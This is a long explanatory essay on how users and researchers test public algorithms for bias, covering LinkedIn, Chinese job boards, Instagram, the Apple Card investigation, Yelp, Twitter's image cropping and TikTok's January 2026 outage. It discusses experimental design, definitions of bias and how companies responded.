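A group of volunteers could have separated these explanations without access to LinkedIn's code, provided that the women who switched were chosen at random. Women who choose when to switch tend to do so in a bad week, and women who are keen to take part may differ from those who are not. Random assignment guards against both problems, as it did in the résumé experiment.

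The organisers could first record everyone's reach for a month, then pair women who work in similar fields and have similar audiences. In each pair, a coin toss would determine which woman sets her gender to male. The other would make a trivial edit to her profile at the same time, in case editing itself has an effect. Both would then publish the same two posts, written in advance and unrelated to gender or the experiment, on days chosen beforehand. One would start with the first post and the other with the second, and a few days later they would swap, so that each post appears once under each setting.

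With the volunteers' consent, an organiser could change the gender setting without telling them which group they were in, because women who know they are posting "as a man" may reply to comments more eagerly or write bolder ones. Volunteers would also need to avoid reacting to one another's posts, and it would help to recruit them from circles with little overlap so that they were not competing for the same audience.

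The organisers would compare the change in reach among the women who switched with the change among those who did not. Suppose that reach rises by 80% in the first group and by 50% in the second. The switchers' reach would presumably have risen by 50% anyway, because of the season, the algorithm or a recovery from a bad month. The estimated effect of the switch is then 1.8 ÷ 1.5 = 1.2, an increase of 20%. A woman in the first group who looked only at her own figures could easily have attributed the whole 80% to the switch.

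To test all three explanations, the organisers could independently vary the setting, the wording, and the visible name and photograph. Two versions of each would make eight combinations, from an unchanged profile to one that is male in every respect. Each version of a feature would go to half the volunteers, so everyone's results would count towards all three comparisons. If only the setting mattered, reworded posts would do no better than the originals. If wording mattered, rewording posts should help women who kept their own names.

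Such a test would be hard to run. If a volunteer's reach typically changes by chance by a factor of nearly three between periods, detecting a doubling would take about 33 women in each group, and detecting a 20% advantage would take about 470. Many professionals would also be unwilling to mislead their contacts with a false name and photograph. The version that changes only the setting avoids that problem and tests the claim that LinkedIn has denied most clearly.

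LinkedIn could run that version far more easily. It could take a large random sample of posts, have its ranking system score each one twice, changing only the author's gender setting, and publish how many scores differed. If the system does not use the setting, no scores should differ.

### Identical profiles on Chinese job boards

The economists Zhang and Kuhn (2025) achieved much tighter control in testing another kind of recommendation system. In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, they tested China's four largest job boards, which suggest vacancies to job seekers. They created 2,240 fictitious job seekers in pairs that differed only in gender and a name to match it. Both members of a pair had the same education, experience, wage, city and occupation, and were looking for the same type of job.

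The two profiles in each pair also went through the same steps at the same time. When they first logged in, the researchers recorded the jobs each was shown before it had done anything on the site. Two weeks later both logged in again and applied to the top ten jobs on their lists, and they repeated this twice more at two-week intervals. Because both profiles followed the same rule, differences in their recommendations could not result from one applying more selectively or ambitiously than the other. A change to a board's algorithm during the experiment would normally have affected both profiles in a pair.

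Across the experiment, 87.6% of the recommended jobs were the same for the man and the woman. Among the jobs that only one of them saw, those shown to men paid 1.54% more. Since those jobs made up 12.4% of the lists, the gap over all recommendations was about 0.2%. Jobs recommended to women required 0.9% less experience and more often contained words that people associate with women, such as "patient" and "careful", or requirements about appearance. Those recommended only to men more often mentioned leadership and work under pressure.

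A gap of 0.2% is far too small for a job seeker to notice by comparing her list with a friend's. Zhang and Kuhn could measure it because they had 177,320 recommendations and very little else differed between the lists. The differences were present at the first log-in, before any profile had applied for a job or drawn a reaction from a recruiter, so the boards must have been using the declared gender or the name. The researchers think it was probably the declared gender, which every user had to provide and which Chinese law allowed the boards to use.

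The design included no two identical profiles of the same gender, because each group of four contained a younger and an older man and a younger and an older woman. Comparing such profiles would have shown how much two lists differ by chance, and therefore how much of the 12.4% was related to gender. However, chance can't explain why the men's jobs paid more on average across so many pairs. The profiles in each pair also sought work in the same narrow occupation, so the 0.2% excludes any steering of women towards lower-paid occupations. The researchers collected their data between July 2020 and April 2021, so the result is a poor guide to the boards' current systems.

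The small gap on the job boards is not evidence that any gap on LinkedIn's feed was small, because pay in recommended jobs and the audience for a post are different outcomes, and LinkedIn operates under different laws. A feed is also harder to audit. A post's reach depends on thousands of readers whose behaviour no researcher controls, whereas a job board shows its recommendations before any employer has to respond. The LinkedIn users could still have borrowed the job-board audit's use of a second profile, treated exactly like the first at the same moment.

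### One new Instagram account

Using a new account removes the account's history as a confounder, which LinkedIn users could not avoid. In November 2026, Harrison Dupré, a reporter for the technology news site Futurism, used a new account to test Instagram after a watchdog group, the Nexus Project, reported that the platform promoted antisemitic posts. *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms* (Dupré, 2026) describes searching for "synagogue", "Jewish people", "rabbi" and "Judaism".

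The first searches returned mixed results, including a travel video about beautiful synagogues near hateful memes and conspiracy theories. Harrison Dupré tapped on some of the hateful posts and scrolled through a few of the accounts that shared them, but did not like or follow anything. Within 20 minutes antisemitic conspiracy theories had appeared in the home feed, and within an hour they filled it. Repeating the original searches then brought up almost nothing but bigoted and conspiratorial posts.

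The reporter's test is good evidence that a new Instagram account could go from neutral searches to a feed full of antisemitism in an hour, without a single like or follow. Some of the hateful posts appeared in the first searches, before the reporter had tapped on anything, so later behaviour can't explain those. Meta, which owns Instagram, objected that creating an account to engage with certain content is "not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". That objection bears on how often ordinary users have this experience, but it doesn't refute the finding that it can happen.

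The cause is less clear. Harrison Dupré first writes that "all I did was search for a few neutral terms", but later acknowledges that the feed changed after "even a passing interest in conspiracy posts". The taps also signaled interest. A feed that turns hateful because someone searched for "rabbi" has a different fault from one that turns hateful because someone opened several hateful posts, though both are serious. A single account made both the searches and the taps, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

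A second account could have made the same searches and opened only ordinary posts, such as the synagogue video. If its feed had also filled with antisemitism, the taps on hateful posts would not have been necessary to produce that result. A third could have searched for an unrelated topic, such as gardening, and opened the same hateful posts through direct links, to test whether the taps were enough without the searches. A fourth could have searched for gardening and opened only gardening posts, to show what Instagram was recommending to new users that day anyway.

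All four accounts would have needed to start at the same time, on similar phones in the same place, and to spend equally long on each post, since a feed may count a pause as interest. Several accounts of each kind would have been better still, because two new accounts used identically may get different posts.

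## What counts as bias

People can agree on what an algorithm did and still disagree about whether it was biased. When David Heinemeier Hansson called the Apple Card sexist in November 2019, nobody disputed that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, replied that it did not collect or consider applicants' sex or marital status. Both could be right, because Hansson was talking about the algorithm's results and the bank about its inputs.

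In disputes over public algorithms, "bias" can mean that somebody intended to disadvantage a group, that the algorithm uses a protected trait such as sex or race, that groups get unequal outcomes, or that the result is demeaning. Users can provide good evidence for some of these claims and almost none for others.

### Four meanings and the evidence for each

An algorithm's outputs rarely reveal whether the people responsible for it intended to discriminate. The same gap in results between women and men could come from prejudice, carelessness or old data that nobody checked. To establish intent, investigators need internal messages, written policies or testimony from staff. Regulators can demand this evidence, but users usually can't.

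An auditor can find out whether an algorithm uses a protected trait by inspecting its inputs, or by changing only the trait and seeing whether the output changes, as Zhang and Kuhn did with gender on Chinese job boards. The difficulty is proxies, which are inputs that correlate with the trait closely enough to stand in for it. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 35 people who work in or around American lending, including engineers, lawyers and regulators, reports that lenders typically review a model's inputs one by one. Some sort them into red, yellow and green lists. They ban red inputs, analyse yellow ones further, and accept green ones because they clearly relate to creditworthiness. Someone still has to decide how strongly an input must correlate with sex before it goes on the red list.

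A lender can deliberately exclude women without using sex as an input, by choosing other inputs that count against them. It can also use sex as an input without hostile intent, for instance to correct a model that underrates women. American law generally treats both as disparate treatment. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) defines disparate treatment as intentional discrimination on the basis of a protected characteristic, and gives the example of an algorithm that includes the characteristic or a proxy and treats groups differently because of it.

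Unequal outcomes fall under disparate impact, which does not require a claimant to prove intent. According to Chien and colleagues, courts generally expect evidence that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, that it is large enough to matter, and that the company's practice caused it. The company can defend the practice as a business necessity, but the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the business about as well. All of this requires data on many people, including those who never complained.

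Measuring bias requires deciding whom to compare. Suppose a bank gives a card to every applicant with a strong credit record and to nobody else. If 600 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women who apply have strong records, the approval rates are 60% for men and 45% for women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 80% suggests possible disparate impact. But if an auditor compares only women and men with equally strong records, the gap disappears, and both calculations are correct. People who consider credit records a fair basis for lending will want to compare applicants with similar records, while people who think the records reflect past discrimination will want to compare the overall rates.

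One authentic example can show that a result is demeaning if people agree on why it is an insult, as with the "gorillas" label in Google Photos. Counting more pictures won't resolve a disagreement about that.

### New York's investigation of the Apple Card

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied to Hansson that his own limit was ten times his wife's. Two days after Hansson's first tweet, New York's Department of Financial Services said it would investigate. It published its report in March 2021.

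The department reviewed several thousand pages of records and written answers from Goldman Sachs and Apple, according to Crowdfund Insider (2021). It also interviewed witnesses and card applicants, and analysed the bank's data on about 400,000 New Yorkers who had applied for the card. FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* explains that the department looked for both kinds of discrimination. Staff checked the bank's policies for signs that it had judged applicants by sex, and a team of examiners checked the applicants' data for unequal outcomes. The examiners used regression, which estimates how much an outcome differs between groups after allowing for other factors, such as income.

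The department found no unlawful discrimination. Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021) reports that women and men with similar credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department also asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had complained of discrimination. Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021) lists the factors the bank named, including credit scores, income, debts, missed payments and the share of available credit in use. The department thought these explanations were consistent with the bank's lending policy.

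The department did find faults in how the companies treated their customers. Banking Dive reports that poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency had undermined trust in the decisions. Hansson had complained that Apple's staff told him nobody was authorised to explain the assessment and that it was "just the algorithm". The companies had also made approved applicants wait six months to appeal against their credit terms, a policy they changed after the investigation began. The department also warned that the data lenders use to build and test a model "can perpetuate unintended biased outcomes", even when the lender breaks no law.

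Readers could easily get different ideas of what the department had ruled out. Banking Dive reported that Goldman Sachs "did not intentionally discriminate", which covers only intent. Orrick reported no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact, a much broader finding. Hansson had said from the start that he cared about what the algorithm did, not what anyone at Apple intended, so a finding about intent alone would not have answered him.

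The department had far better evidence on unequal outcomes than the users did. Its data covered applicants who were content with their limits as well as those who complained, which gave it the denominator that the tweets lacked. Some couples also had the opposite experience. A reporter for Fortune (2019) had a limit of $20,000 and asked her husband to apply. He got $7,500, although their credit scores were almost identical and neither carried any debt.

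### Why spouses get different limits

RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) called Hansson's comparison a "mini-audit". The couple shared all their assets under state law, so the same relevant inputs seemed to have produced very different credit limits. This would be a strong test if the bank had based its decisions on shared assets, but Goldman Sachs said at the time that it judged each applicant individually, so members of one family could get very different decisions, according to MacRumors' *Regulators Looking Into Claims of Gender Discrimination in Apple Card Credit Decisions* (2019).

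American credit bureaus keep a separate file on each person, even after marriage. A joint tax return combines a couple's income but not their borrowing histories. If the mortgage and the oldest credit cards are in the husband's name, he has years of repayments on file. His wife may have a much thinner record despite paying half of every bill, especially if she mostly used his cards as an authorised user.

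Small differences of this kind can grow. Suppose each spouse owes $4,000 on cards in their own name. His cards have a combined limit of $40,000 and hers $5,000, so he is using 10% of his available credit and she is using 80%. Lenders usually treat heavy use of available credit as a sign of risk, so her low limits become a reason to give her another. Chien and colleagues call a related problem cascading bias, in which unfairness in one score passes into every decision that relies on it.

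This explains how the Hanssons could have received such different limits from a bank that ignored their sex. But Hansson also had a point, because if women are less often the main borrower in a marriage, a bank that relies on individual files will tend to offer wives less, even when the couple shares everything. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether lenders ought to judge people by their individual credit history, a question of fairness that the department's data could not answer.

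Across credit cards in general, the average gap between women's and men's limits seems small. Blascak and Tranfaglia (2021), in *Decomposing Gender Differences in Bankcard Credit Limits*, studied 841,125 Americans who had taken out a mortgage in their name alone. After adjusting for credit score, income, location and demographic traits, they found that men's total bank card limit was $1,323 higher than women's, about 4.5% of the average for men. Among people with small limits, women sometimes had slightly higher limits than men, while men had higher limits among people with large ones.

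Blascak and Tranfaglia do not claim to know what caused the gap. A person's combined limit builds up over years and depends on which cards they apply for as well as what lenders offer. The sample also leaves out couples who borrowed together, so it provides limited evidence about the Apple Card complaints. Still, a gap of 4.5% is far smaller than a gap of 20 to 1. If the Apple Card's average gap were also 4.5%, customers comparing limits with their spouses would have had almost no chance of detecting it, and their most striking examples would have had other causes.

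### Was the investigation good enough?

Liz O'Sullivan, writing in TechCrunch in August 2021, rejected the department's conclusion. In a passage that Li and colleagues quote, O'Sullivan had "no doubt" that this and every other credit-scoring algorithm on the market discriminated. The department had published part of its method, which O'Sullivan thought "fell far short of the standards held by modern algorithm auditors".

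There is a good argument for the complaint about method. A bank that leaves sex out of its model relies on what RAND calls "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model can't be unfair about information it isn't given. Suppose such a model uses only the length of an applicant's credit history. Among people with short histories, 10% of men and 6% of women fail to repay. If the model learned from equal numbers of these men and women, it will predict an 8% risk for all of them. The women then get worse terms than their group's repayment record justifies, and the men get better ones.

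A regression that compares women and men with equally short histories would not reveal this, because the model could not tell them apart and the bank offered them the same terms. The fault lies in how well the model's predictions fit each group, and an auditor needs data on who repaid to find it.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses such data from another American lender, an online platform that makes its decisions without human intervention, to compare profits on 79,251 personal loans from 2019. If a lender charges everyone the right price for their risk, loans to women and men should be about equally profitable. But loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, so women were paying too much relative to men. The gap is harder to excuse because the lender aimed for higher returns from riskier borrowers and counted men as the riskier group.

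The platform would not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built a model from the same inputs, which left out race and sex. They found that it overestimated women's risk but underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, whose loans returned only 7.7%. This kind of error can therefore also favour a group that people expect it to harm. Blascak and Tranfaglia doubt that lenders treat women differently, partly because they think automated decisions leave little room for bias. The results weaken that argument, even though the researchers had to infer borrowers' sex from their first names and their race from surnames and addresses.

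Coots and colleagues could correct the errors by adding race and sex to the model, but they point out that a lender who did so would break fair lending law. Removing unequal pricing on that platform would therefore have required using protected traits, which is bias in another sense.

Neither Goodwin nor Orrick mentions any comparison of how well women and men with the same predicted risk repaid their Apple Card debts. When Hansson complained, the card was only about three months old and there was little repayment history to study, but by March 2021 there was more than a year of it. If the department relied on regression alone, it could have missed the kind of error that Coots and colleagues found.

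However, O'Sullivan's "standards" were less settled than the word suggests. Almost all the lenders who spoke to Black and colleagues tested their models for discrimination, but their methods varied widely, and several complained that regulators had never told them which measure to use. One was satisfied if a model's predictions did not widen the historical gap in defaults between groups. Many looked for fairer models by removing one input at a time, while a few built thousands of models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. A demanding auditor in 2021 could reasonably have asked New York for that kind of search, but could not have cited a rule requiring one.

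O'Sullivan's confidence that the algorithm discriminated is harder to defend. According to the same passage, researchers lacked the models and data needed to check. A weak test can miss discrimination, so finding none does not settle the question, and Coots and colleagues studied a different lender with a different product. The department had good grounds for saying that the bank treated women and men with similar files alike, but it is still unknown whether those files predicted women's repayment as well as men's.

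One federal agency has also narrowed its legal definition of discrimination since then. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rules on credit had recognised disparate impact since 1977. In April 2026 the bureau published a new version, effective from 21 July, that expressly removes disparate impact, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. The bureau had already told Congress that it was concentrating on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Examiners who look only for evidence of intent have little reason to compare the outcomes of 400,000 applicants.

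The rule does not settle what the underlying law means, and Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read that law as covering disparate impact. But the change may affect how much testing lenders do. One of the lawyers Black and colleagues interviewed said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

### Yelp and the businesses that would not advertise

Business owners alleged that Yelp punished firms for refusing to advertise. This is a claim about motive, and the alleged bias did not involve a protected trait. Shen and colleagues write that the owners came together to "verify its bias" against such firms, but the owners had observed only that reviews went missing after they refused sales calls.

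Coincidence alone would cause many business owners to lose a good Yelp review soon after refusing to advertise. Suppose that 10,000 owners refuse in a given month, and that each week Yelp's filter hides a good review of 3% of businesses for reasons unrelated to advertising. About 300 owners will then lose a good review in the week after refusing. Each will have a story that sounds like punishment, and they can find one another on a forum. If another 1,000 owners agree to advertise, about 30 will also lose a good review in the week after agreeing, but they will have no reason to connect the two events.

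The owners could have made a stronger case by pooling their records, then comparing the week after a refusal with other weeks, and businesses that refused with businesses that paid. Suppose 6% of businesses lost a good review in the week after refusing, compared with 3% otherwise. That would be suspicious, but it wouldn't show motive. A sales call might prompt owners to look at their pages more closely, or to ask satisfied customers for reviews. If the filter tends to hide reviews by people who have written few others, as some forum users proposed, many of those new reviews would soon disappear.

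The owner of an animal hospital alleged that a Yelp salesperson had offered to move two negative reviews to the bottom of the search results and let the hospital choose the order of the reviews on its profile if it bought $300 a month of advertising for a year (AAHA, *Small businesses face another defeat in extortion claim against Yelp*, 2014). If the account is accurate, it bears directly on motive, because an employee explicitly linked payment to the treatment of reviews. But it concerns a favour for advertisers, and doesn't show that Yelp hid good reviews of firms that declined to advertise. Yelp denied doing anything that amounted to extortion.

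The animal hospital and three other business owners brought a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position, accusing Yelp of extorting advertising payments by manipulating reviews and writing negative ones itself. A district court dismissed the case, and in 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in an opinion by Judge Marsha Berzon. Many more owners complained to the Federal Trade Commission, but such complaints don't lead to a ruling on whether the person complaining is right.

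The courts dismissed the case at an early stage, when judges ask whether the alleged facts would break the law if true, so they did not decide whether Yelp had manipulated anyone's reviews. Justia's *Levitt v. Yelp! Inc., No. 11-17676 (9th Cir. 2014)* (2014) summarises the reasoning. Threatening someone with economic harm to make them pay for a legitimate service is extortion only if that person already had a right to be free of the harm, and the owners had no right to have Yelp display their good reviews. Even if Yelp had done what they said, the judges wrote, it was "at most, hard bargaining" (quoted by Mondaq). The judges also thought the owners had alleged too few facts to make plausible their separate claim that Yelp had written negative reviews.

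Neither the lawsuit nor the ruling proves whether Yelp treated everyone alike. The judges expressly left open whether another legal claim might cover the conduct. A business owner who regards any link between advertising and reviews as bias could accept the entire opinion and still think Yelp was biased.

### What demographic parity leaves out

Business owners on Yelp could not prove the bias they suspected, but Twitter's own researchers could measure the bias that users suspected in its cropping tool. Yee and colleagues tested the tool against demographic parity, the standard under which two groups receive an outcome at the same rate, and found that it fell short. They argue that these measurements still missed part of the users' complaint, because a tool that met the standard could still do representational harm, meaning harm through how it depicts people.

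Representational harm has been defined as harm from a depiction that reinforces the subordination of a group. It includes stereotyping or insulting a group, leaving it out, and failing to recognise its members as human. An auditor who checks for parity counts how often each group gets a certain result, and has to treat that result as equally good or bad for everyone. But the same label can mean different things depending on who is in the picture. If Google Photos had labelled one in 10,000 photographs of people of each race "gorillas", it would have satisfied demographic parity, even though the label would have been a racist insult when applied to a Black person and a silly mistake when applied to a white person.

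An auditor also cannot assume that a tool favours the group it chooses more often. Twitter's tool chose women over men, which seems to be an advantage if what matters is appearing in the preview. But users complained that it sometimes showed women's bodies and cut off their heads. Yee and colleagues connect this with the "male gaze", the habit of depicting women as sexual objects for men to look at. The same tool could therefore benefit women in how often they appear and harm them in how they are shown. The researchers make a similar point about the harms of visibility in facial recognition, which has failed to recognise dark-skinned women accurately while police forces and governments have used it to watch minorities closely.

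Some of what users disliked was unrelated to differences between groups. A crop that treats every group identically can still change a post's meaning in a way its author never intended, which is partly why Twitter gave people more control instead of repairing the model.

Yee and colleagues' argument is convincing about demographic parity but less so about measurement in general. Once people have explained why a result is demeaning, an auditor can count how often it occurs and aim for zero instead of equal rates. The researchers did part of this when they checked a sample of photographs for crops that missed the head. But an auditor can't tell from the numbers whether such a crop is worth counting. The researchers based that judgement on users' complaints, and they recommend combining statistics with qualitative research so that designers hear such objections before they choose a measure.

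Judgements of this kind are difficult to rely on because they can conflict. Yee and colleagues acknowledge that representational harm is hard to formalise because it depends on culture. A company may hear from people who find a result degrading and from others in the same group who don't. An auditor can tell the company how often the result occurs, but that doesn't settle whether people are right to be offended.

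## Effects on public debate and on companies

New York's financial regulator announced its Apple Card investigation two days after Hansson first tweeted about his and his wife's credit limits. Users of Portrait AI, an app that redrew photographs as 18th-century European portraits, complained for 20 months that it made people of colour look white. By the time researchers studied the case, the developer had apologised but had not fixed the app. The Portrait AI users arguably had the better evidence, since anyone could compare a photograph with the resulting portrait. Factors other than the strength of the evidence must therefore affect which organic audits get a response.

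### What people tweeted in four audits

Li and colleagues compared these two cases with Twitter's cropping tool and ImageNet Roulette. They collected 33,597 tweets by searching Twitter for keywords and adding the tweets that the results referred to. Many had nothing to do with the audits, so the researchers labelled 1,200 by hand and trained a program to filter the whole set, which left 17,984. They then sorted 1,800 of these by hand into five roles and trained a second program, which was 88% accurate, to sort the rest.

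Hypothesising tweets suggest why the algorithm behaves as it does or propose a test. Evidence tweets give a picture or personal experience that supports or contradicts a hypothesis. Amplifying tweets share news articles or tag people who might want to join in. Contextualising tweets connect the case to a wider issue, such as bias in AI. Escalating tweets are emotional reactions, usually short and often funny or obscene.

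| | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 11,323 | 2,813 | 1,440 | 2,408 |
| Participants | 10,160 | 2,286 | 1,226 | 1,687 |
| Participants with more than one tweet | 5.9% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Hypothesising | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Evidence | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Amplification | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Context | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
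| Escalation | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

In the cropping case, 69% of the tweets were emotional reactions, about 10% offered evidence and 6% hypotheses, so the experiments with ties, smiles and negatives were a small part of what people posted. Only about 600 of the 10,160 participants tweeted more than once.

These shares are less precise than their decimals imply. The program processed only the text of the tweets, not the pictures. In one of the researchers' examples of escalation, a user asks why Portrait AI had treated them "like that" and adds a link. If the link led to the portrait, the tweet was also evidence. Conversely, many of the Portrait AI tweets that count as evidence came from people sharing their portraits for fun. An error rate of 12% also makes the smallest shares unreliable, such as the 0.1% for ImageNet Roulette, or four tweets.

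The collection of cropping tweets also seems incomplete. Li and colleagues counted 10,926 retweets for the whole case, but Know Your Meme had counted 62,200 for Arcieri's tweet alone. Either their search missed the most widely shared tweet of the audit or the two counts measured different things.

### Does outrage get results?

Li and colleagues conclude that amplification and escalation seem "especially critical" for getting companies and authorities to respond. A single angry tweet achieves little, but thousands can push a case into Twitter's trending topics, where journalists may notice it and write articles that reach the company or a regulator. The researchers argue that an organic audit may depend on large numbers of people who each do very little, though critics might dismiss their tweets as "slacktivism", meaning activism that takes almost no effort.

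They also found that the people who tweeted most were rarely those whose tweets spread furthest. In the ImageNet Roulette, Portrait AI and Apple Card cases, only one account per case was in the top ten on both measures. That account was Hansson's in the Apple Card case and Kate Crawford's in the ImageNet Roulette case.

The figures give the conclusion some support, because amplification and escalation made up a larger share of the tweets in the three cases that led to action than in the one that did not. The share was 74% for Twitter's cropping, which the company changed; 44% for ImageNet Roulette, where ImageNet's managers removed about 600,000 pictures; and 85% for the Apple Card, which New York investigated. It was 26% for Portrait AI, the case without such action. But with only four cases, there is a one-in-four chance that this case would have the lowest share by luck.

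Adding the two roles together also hides how different the successful cases were. Only about eight of the Apple Card tweets were emotional reactions, so outrage on Twitter is very unlikely to have been essential in that case. Amplification was the least common role in the cropping case.

A bigger problem is that the tweets peaked after the official responses had begun. Tweets about the Apple Card peaked on 11 November 2019, two days after the regulator announced its investigation. Tweets about cropping peaked on 21 September 2020, the day after Twitter's first official statement. Much of the attention may therefore have been a result of the response. The Apple Card tweets run to January 2022, and many share news articles, some about later events. The 85% share of amplification among them cannot explain a decision that the regulator made in the first two days.

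Finally, Li and colleagues deliberately chose well-known cases. Suppose 1,000 complaints cause equal outrage and companies respond to 30 of them. Those responses make news, so a researcher looking for famous cases will find many of the 30 and few of the remaining 970, and outrage will appear to work far more often than it does. A fair test would follow a sample of complaints from the day users posted them, before anyone knew which would succeed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify causes from their descriptive figures.

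### Why few people joined some complaints

In January 2019, 20 months before the racial complaint, people complained that the same Twitter tool had cropped out two women's heads. According to Shen and colleagues, some of them were computer science researchers with relevant expertise. Few others joined them, and Twitter changed nothing until the racial complaint. It then began showing ordinary photos in full, which removed the cause of both complaints.

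Interest grew in November 2020, when another user, apparently unconnected with the earlier discussions, tested the tool for gender bias. The thread drew almost four times as much engagement as the previous ones, which counts against one explanation that Shen and colleagues consider, that Twitter users cared less about gender than about race.

The odds of reproducing each complaint support the idea that the racial audit grew because its tests were easy to copy. Even if the tool had no preference, about half of the people who pasted a white face and a Black face into a tall strip would have seen the white face in the crop, which gave them a picture worth posting. But Yee and colleagues found that at most three in 100 crops of women missed the head. At that rate, a user who tried ten pictures of women would have had a 26% chance of seeing at least one bad crop. Most people who tried to repeat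 the 2019 complaint would have seen nothing wrong and lost interest, although the fault was real and common in red-carpet photographs.

The ease of copying a test does not explain the other cases. Portrait AI was as easy to test as the cropping tool, because users only had to upload a photograph of themselves. The Apple Card was very hard to test, because a customer and their spouse both had to apply for a card, which could affect their credit ratings.

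The fame of the participants better explains the Apple Card case. Hansson, Wozniak and the musician John Legend all took part, and the ten accounts whose tweets spread furthest had a median of about 123,000 followers. The median was about 7,400 in the cropping case, not far above the 4,700 for Portrait AI. Li and colleagues counted followers at the time of their analysis, so some of these people may have gained followers because of the audits. Fame also doesn't explain the difference between the two cropping complaints, because the people who started them had similar followings.

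The prominence of the Black Lives Matter movement in 2020 may have drawn attention to the complaint about racial bias in the cropping tool. But complaints about racial bias in Portrait AI, which began around May of that year, never exceeded 102 tweets in a day, compared with a peak of 3,378 for the cropping tool.

The outcome probably also depended on who received the complaint. Twitter's employees could read the criticism on their own site and could stop cropping most photos without harming the business. New York's regulator could demand a bank's records. Portrait AI appears to have been the work of one developer, who added a note to the app's description saying "We are so sorry" and explaining that its training pictures were mostly portraits of Europeans. The developer promised to fix the problem soon. The fault was already clear, but fixing it required a different collection of portraits,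 and few journalists were asking about it.

A complaint can lead a company to make changes without much publicity. Booking.com lowered its minimum score even though the complaint had received little coverage. Yelp's accusers received years of publicity but did not prove their case. Clear evidence may be most effective when a fault is indisputable and easy to correct.

### What a response is worth

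According to DeVrio and colleagues, companies frequently respond to concerns about algorithmic harm only when they face both significant evidence and negative consequences, and even then they often just issue a statement. For example, families criticised Amazon because it automatically recommended products that people had used for suicide. Amazon answered that customer safety was a top concern but continued to sell the products. Responses can also be short-lived, as when Elon Musk bought Twitter and disbanded its AI ethics team.

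Withdrawing a feature also has drawbacks, and an outcry over one product can lead a company to withhold another that some people would have wanted despite its errors. Li and colleagues describe software that could have told people with visual disabilities the apparent race, gender and disabilities of people in pictures. Potential users saw many benefits but also worried about errors and discrimination. The company decided not to release the software, probably because it feared bad publicity.

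### TikTok and the word "Epstein"

In January 2026, users accused TikTok of political censorship, and many public figures repeated the claim before anyone had tested it properly. On 22 January, a joint venture with mostly American investors had taken over the app's US business. Its main investors included Oracle, a technology company led by Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump.

Over the next few days, users reported that they could not post videos about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or the fatal shootings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, or that these videos got no views. Others could not send private messages containing the word "Epstein", the late sex offender whose connection to Trump had troubled the administration for months. According to Michigan Public's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026), an NPR report,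 they received an automatic warning that TikTok had not sent the message "to protect our community".

Politicians reacted quickly. On 26 January, California Governor Gavin Newsom accused TikTok of suppressing criticism of Trump and began a review of whether it had broken state law, according to Reuters' *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026). Newsom's post featured one apparent user's difficulty with the word "Epstein". Senator Chris Murphy and the singer Billie Eilish had raised similar concerns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom spearheads investigation into TikTok for alleged suppression of anti-Trump content*. California state senator Scott Wiener said that "TikTok is now state-controlled media" (Reason, 2026). Lawmakers in the European Union also called for investigations.

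TikTok blamed a power cut at a US data centre, which it said had caused a "cascading systems failure". Oracle said bad weather had caused the power cut. In a statement quoted by Complete Music Update (2026), TikTok warned that uploads might fail and that the app might wrongly show zero views or likes. If so, a screenshot showing zero views did not prove that nobody had seen the video. A TikTok spokesman said that the company had no rule against the name "Epstein" in messages and was investigating the problem.

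NPR's tests found that some TikTok users could send the word "Epstein" in direct messages and others could not. Newsom's office got the same warning when it sent the word in a test message, according to IBTimes UK's *TikTok Probes 'Epstein' Block in DMs*. These tests confirmed the existence claim, that TikTok had blocked a message containing the word. The accusation of censorship was a comparison claim, that TikTok treated this word differently from others. Nobody could test that claim by sending "Epstein" alone.

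A journalist named Lawler tested words other than "Epstein". The Express Tribune (2026) reports that TikTok was blocking many single-word messages, even "test", while a longer sentence containing "Epstein" went through. This control removed most of the reason to think that TikTok had singled out the name. It did not explain why a power cut would produce a warning about community guidelines, and TikTok said at the time that it was still looking for the exact cause.

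In a television interview carried by WEDU, the journalist Jacob Ward said the failures seemed to affect every kind of creator, including cooks and makeup artists. Someone who followed mainly political accounts would have heard mostly about failures affecting political videos.

### What researchers found

Benjamin Guinaudeau, a professor at Université Laval, and seven other academics made that comparison systematically in *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, published by Good Authority in early 2026. Using more than 100,000 public videos, they tracked how many contained words such as "ice", "alex pretti", "renee good", "trump" and "epstein" in their descriptions or other data, and how many views those videos received. They also tracked "recipe" and "oscar", because videos about recipes and the Oscars should have continued as usual if TikTok had been suppressing politics.

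The number of new videos on every topic fell almost to zero on 25 January, when the outage reportedly began, three days after the change of ownership. Posts about ICE and the shootings recovered about 24 hours later, and views of political and non-political videos fell and rebounded together. A broad technical failure explains this pattern much better than political censorship does.

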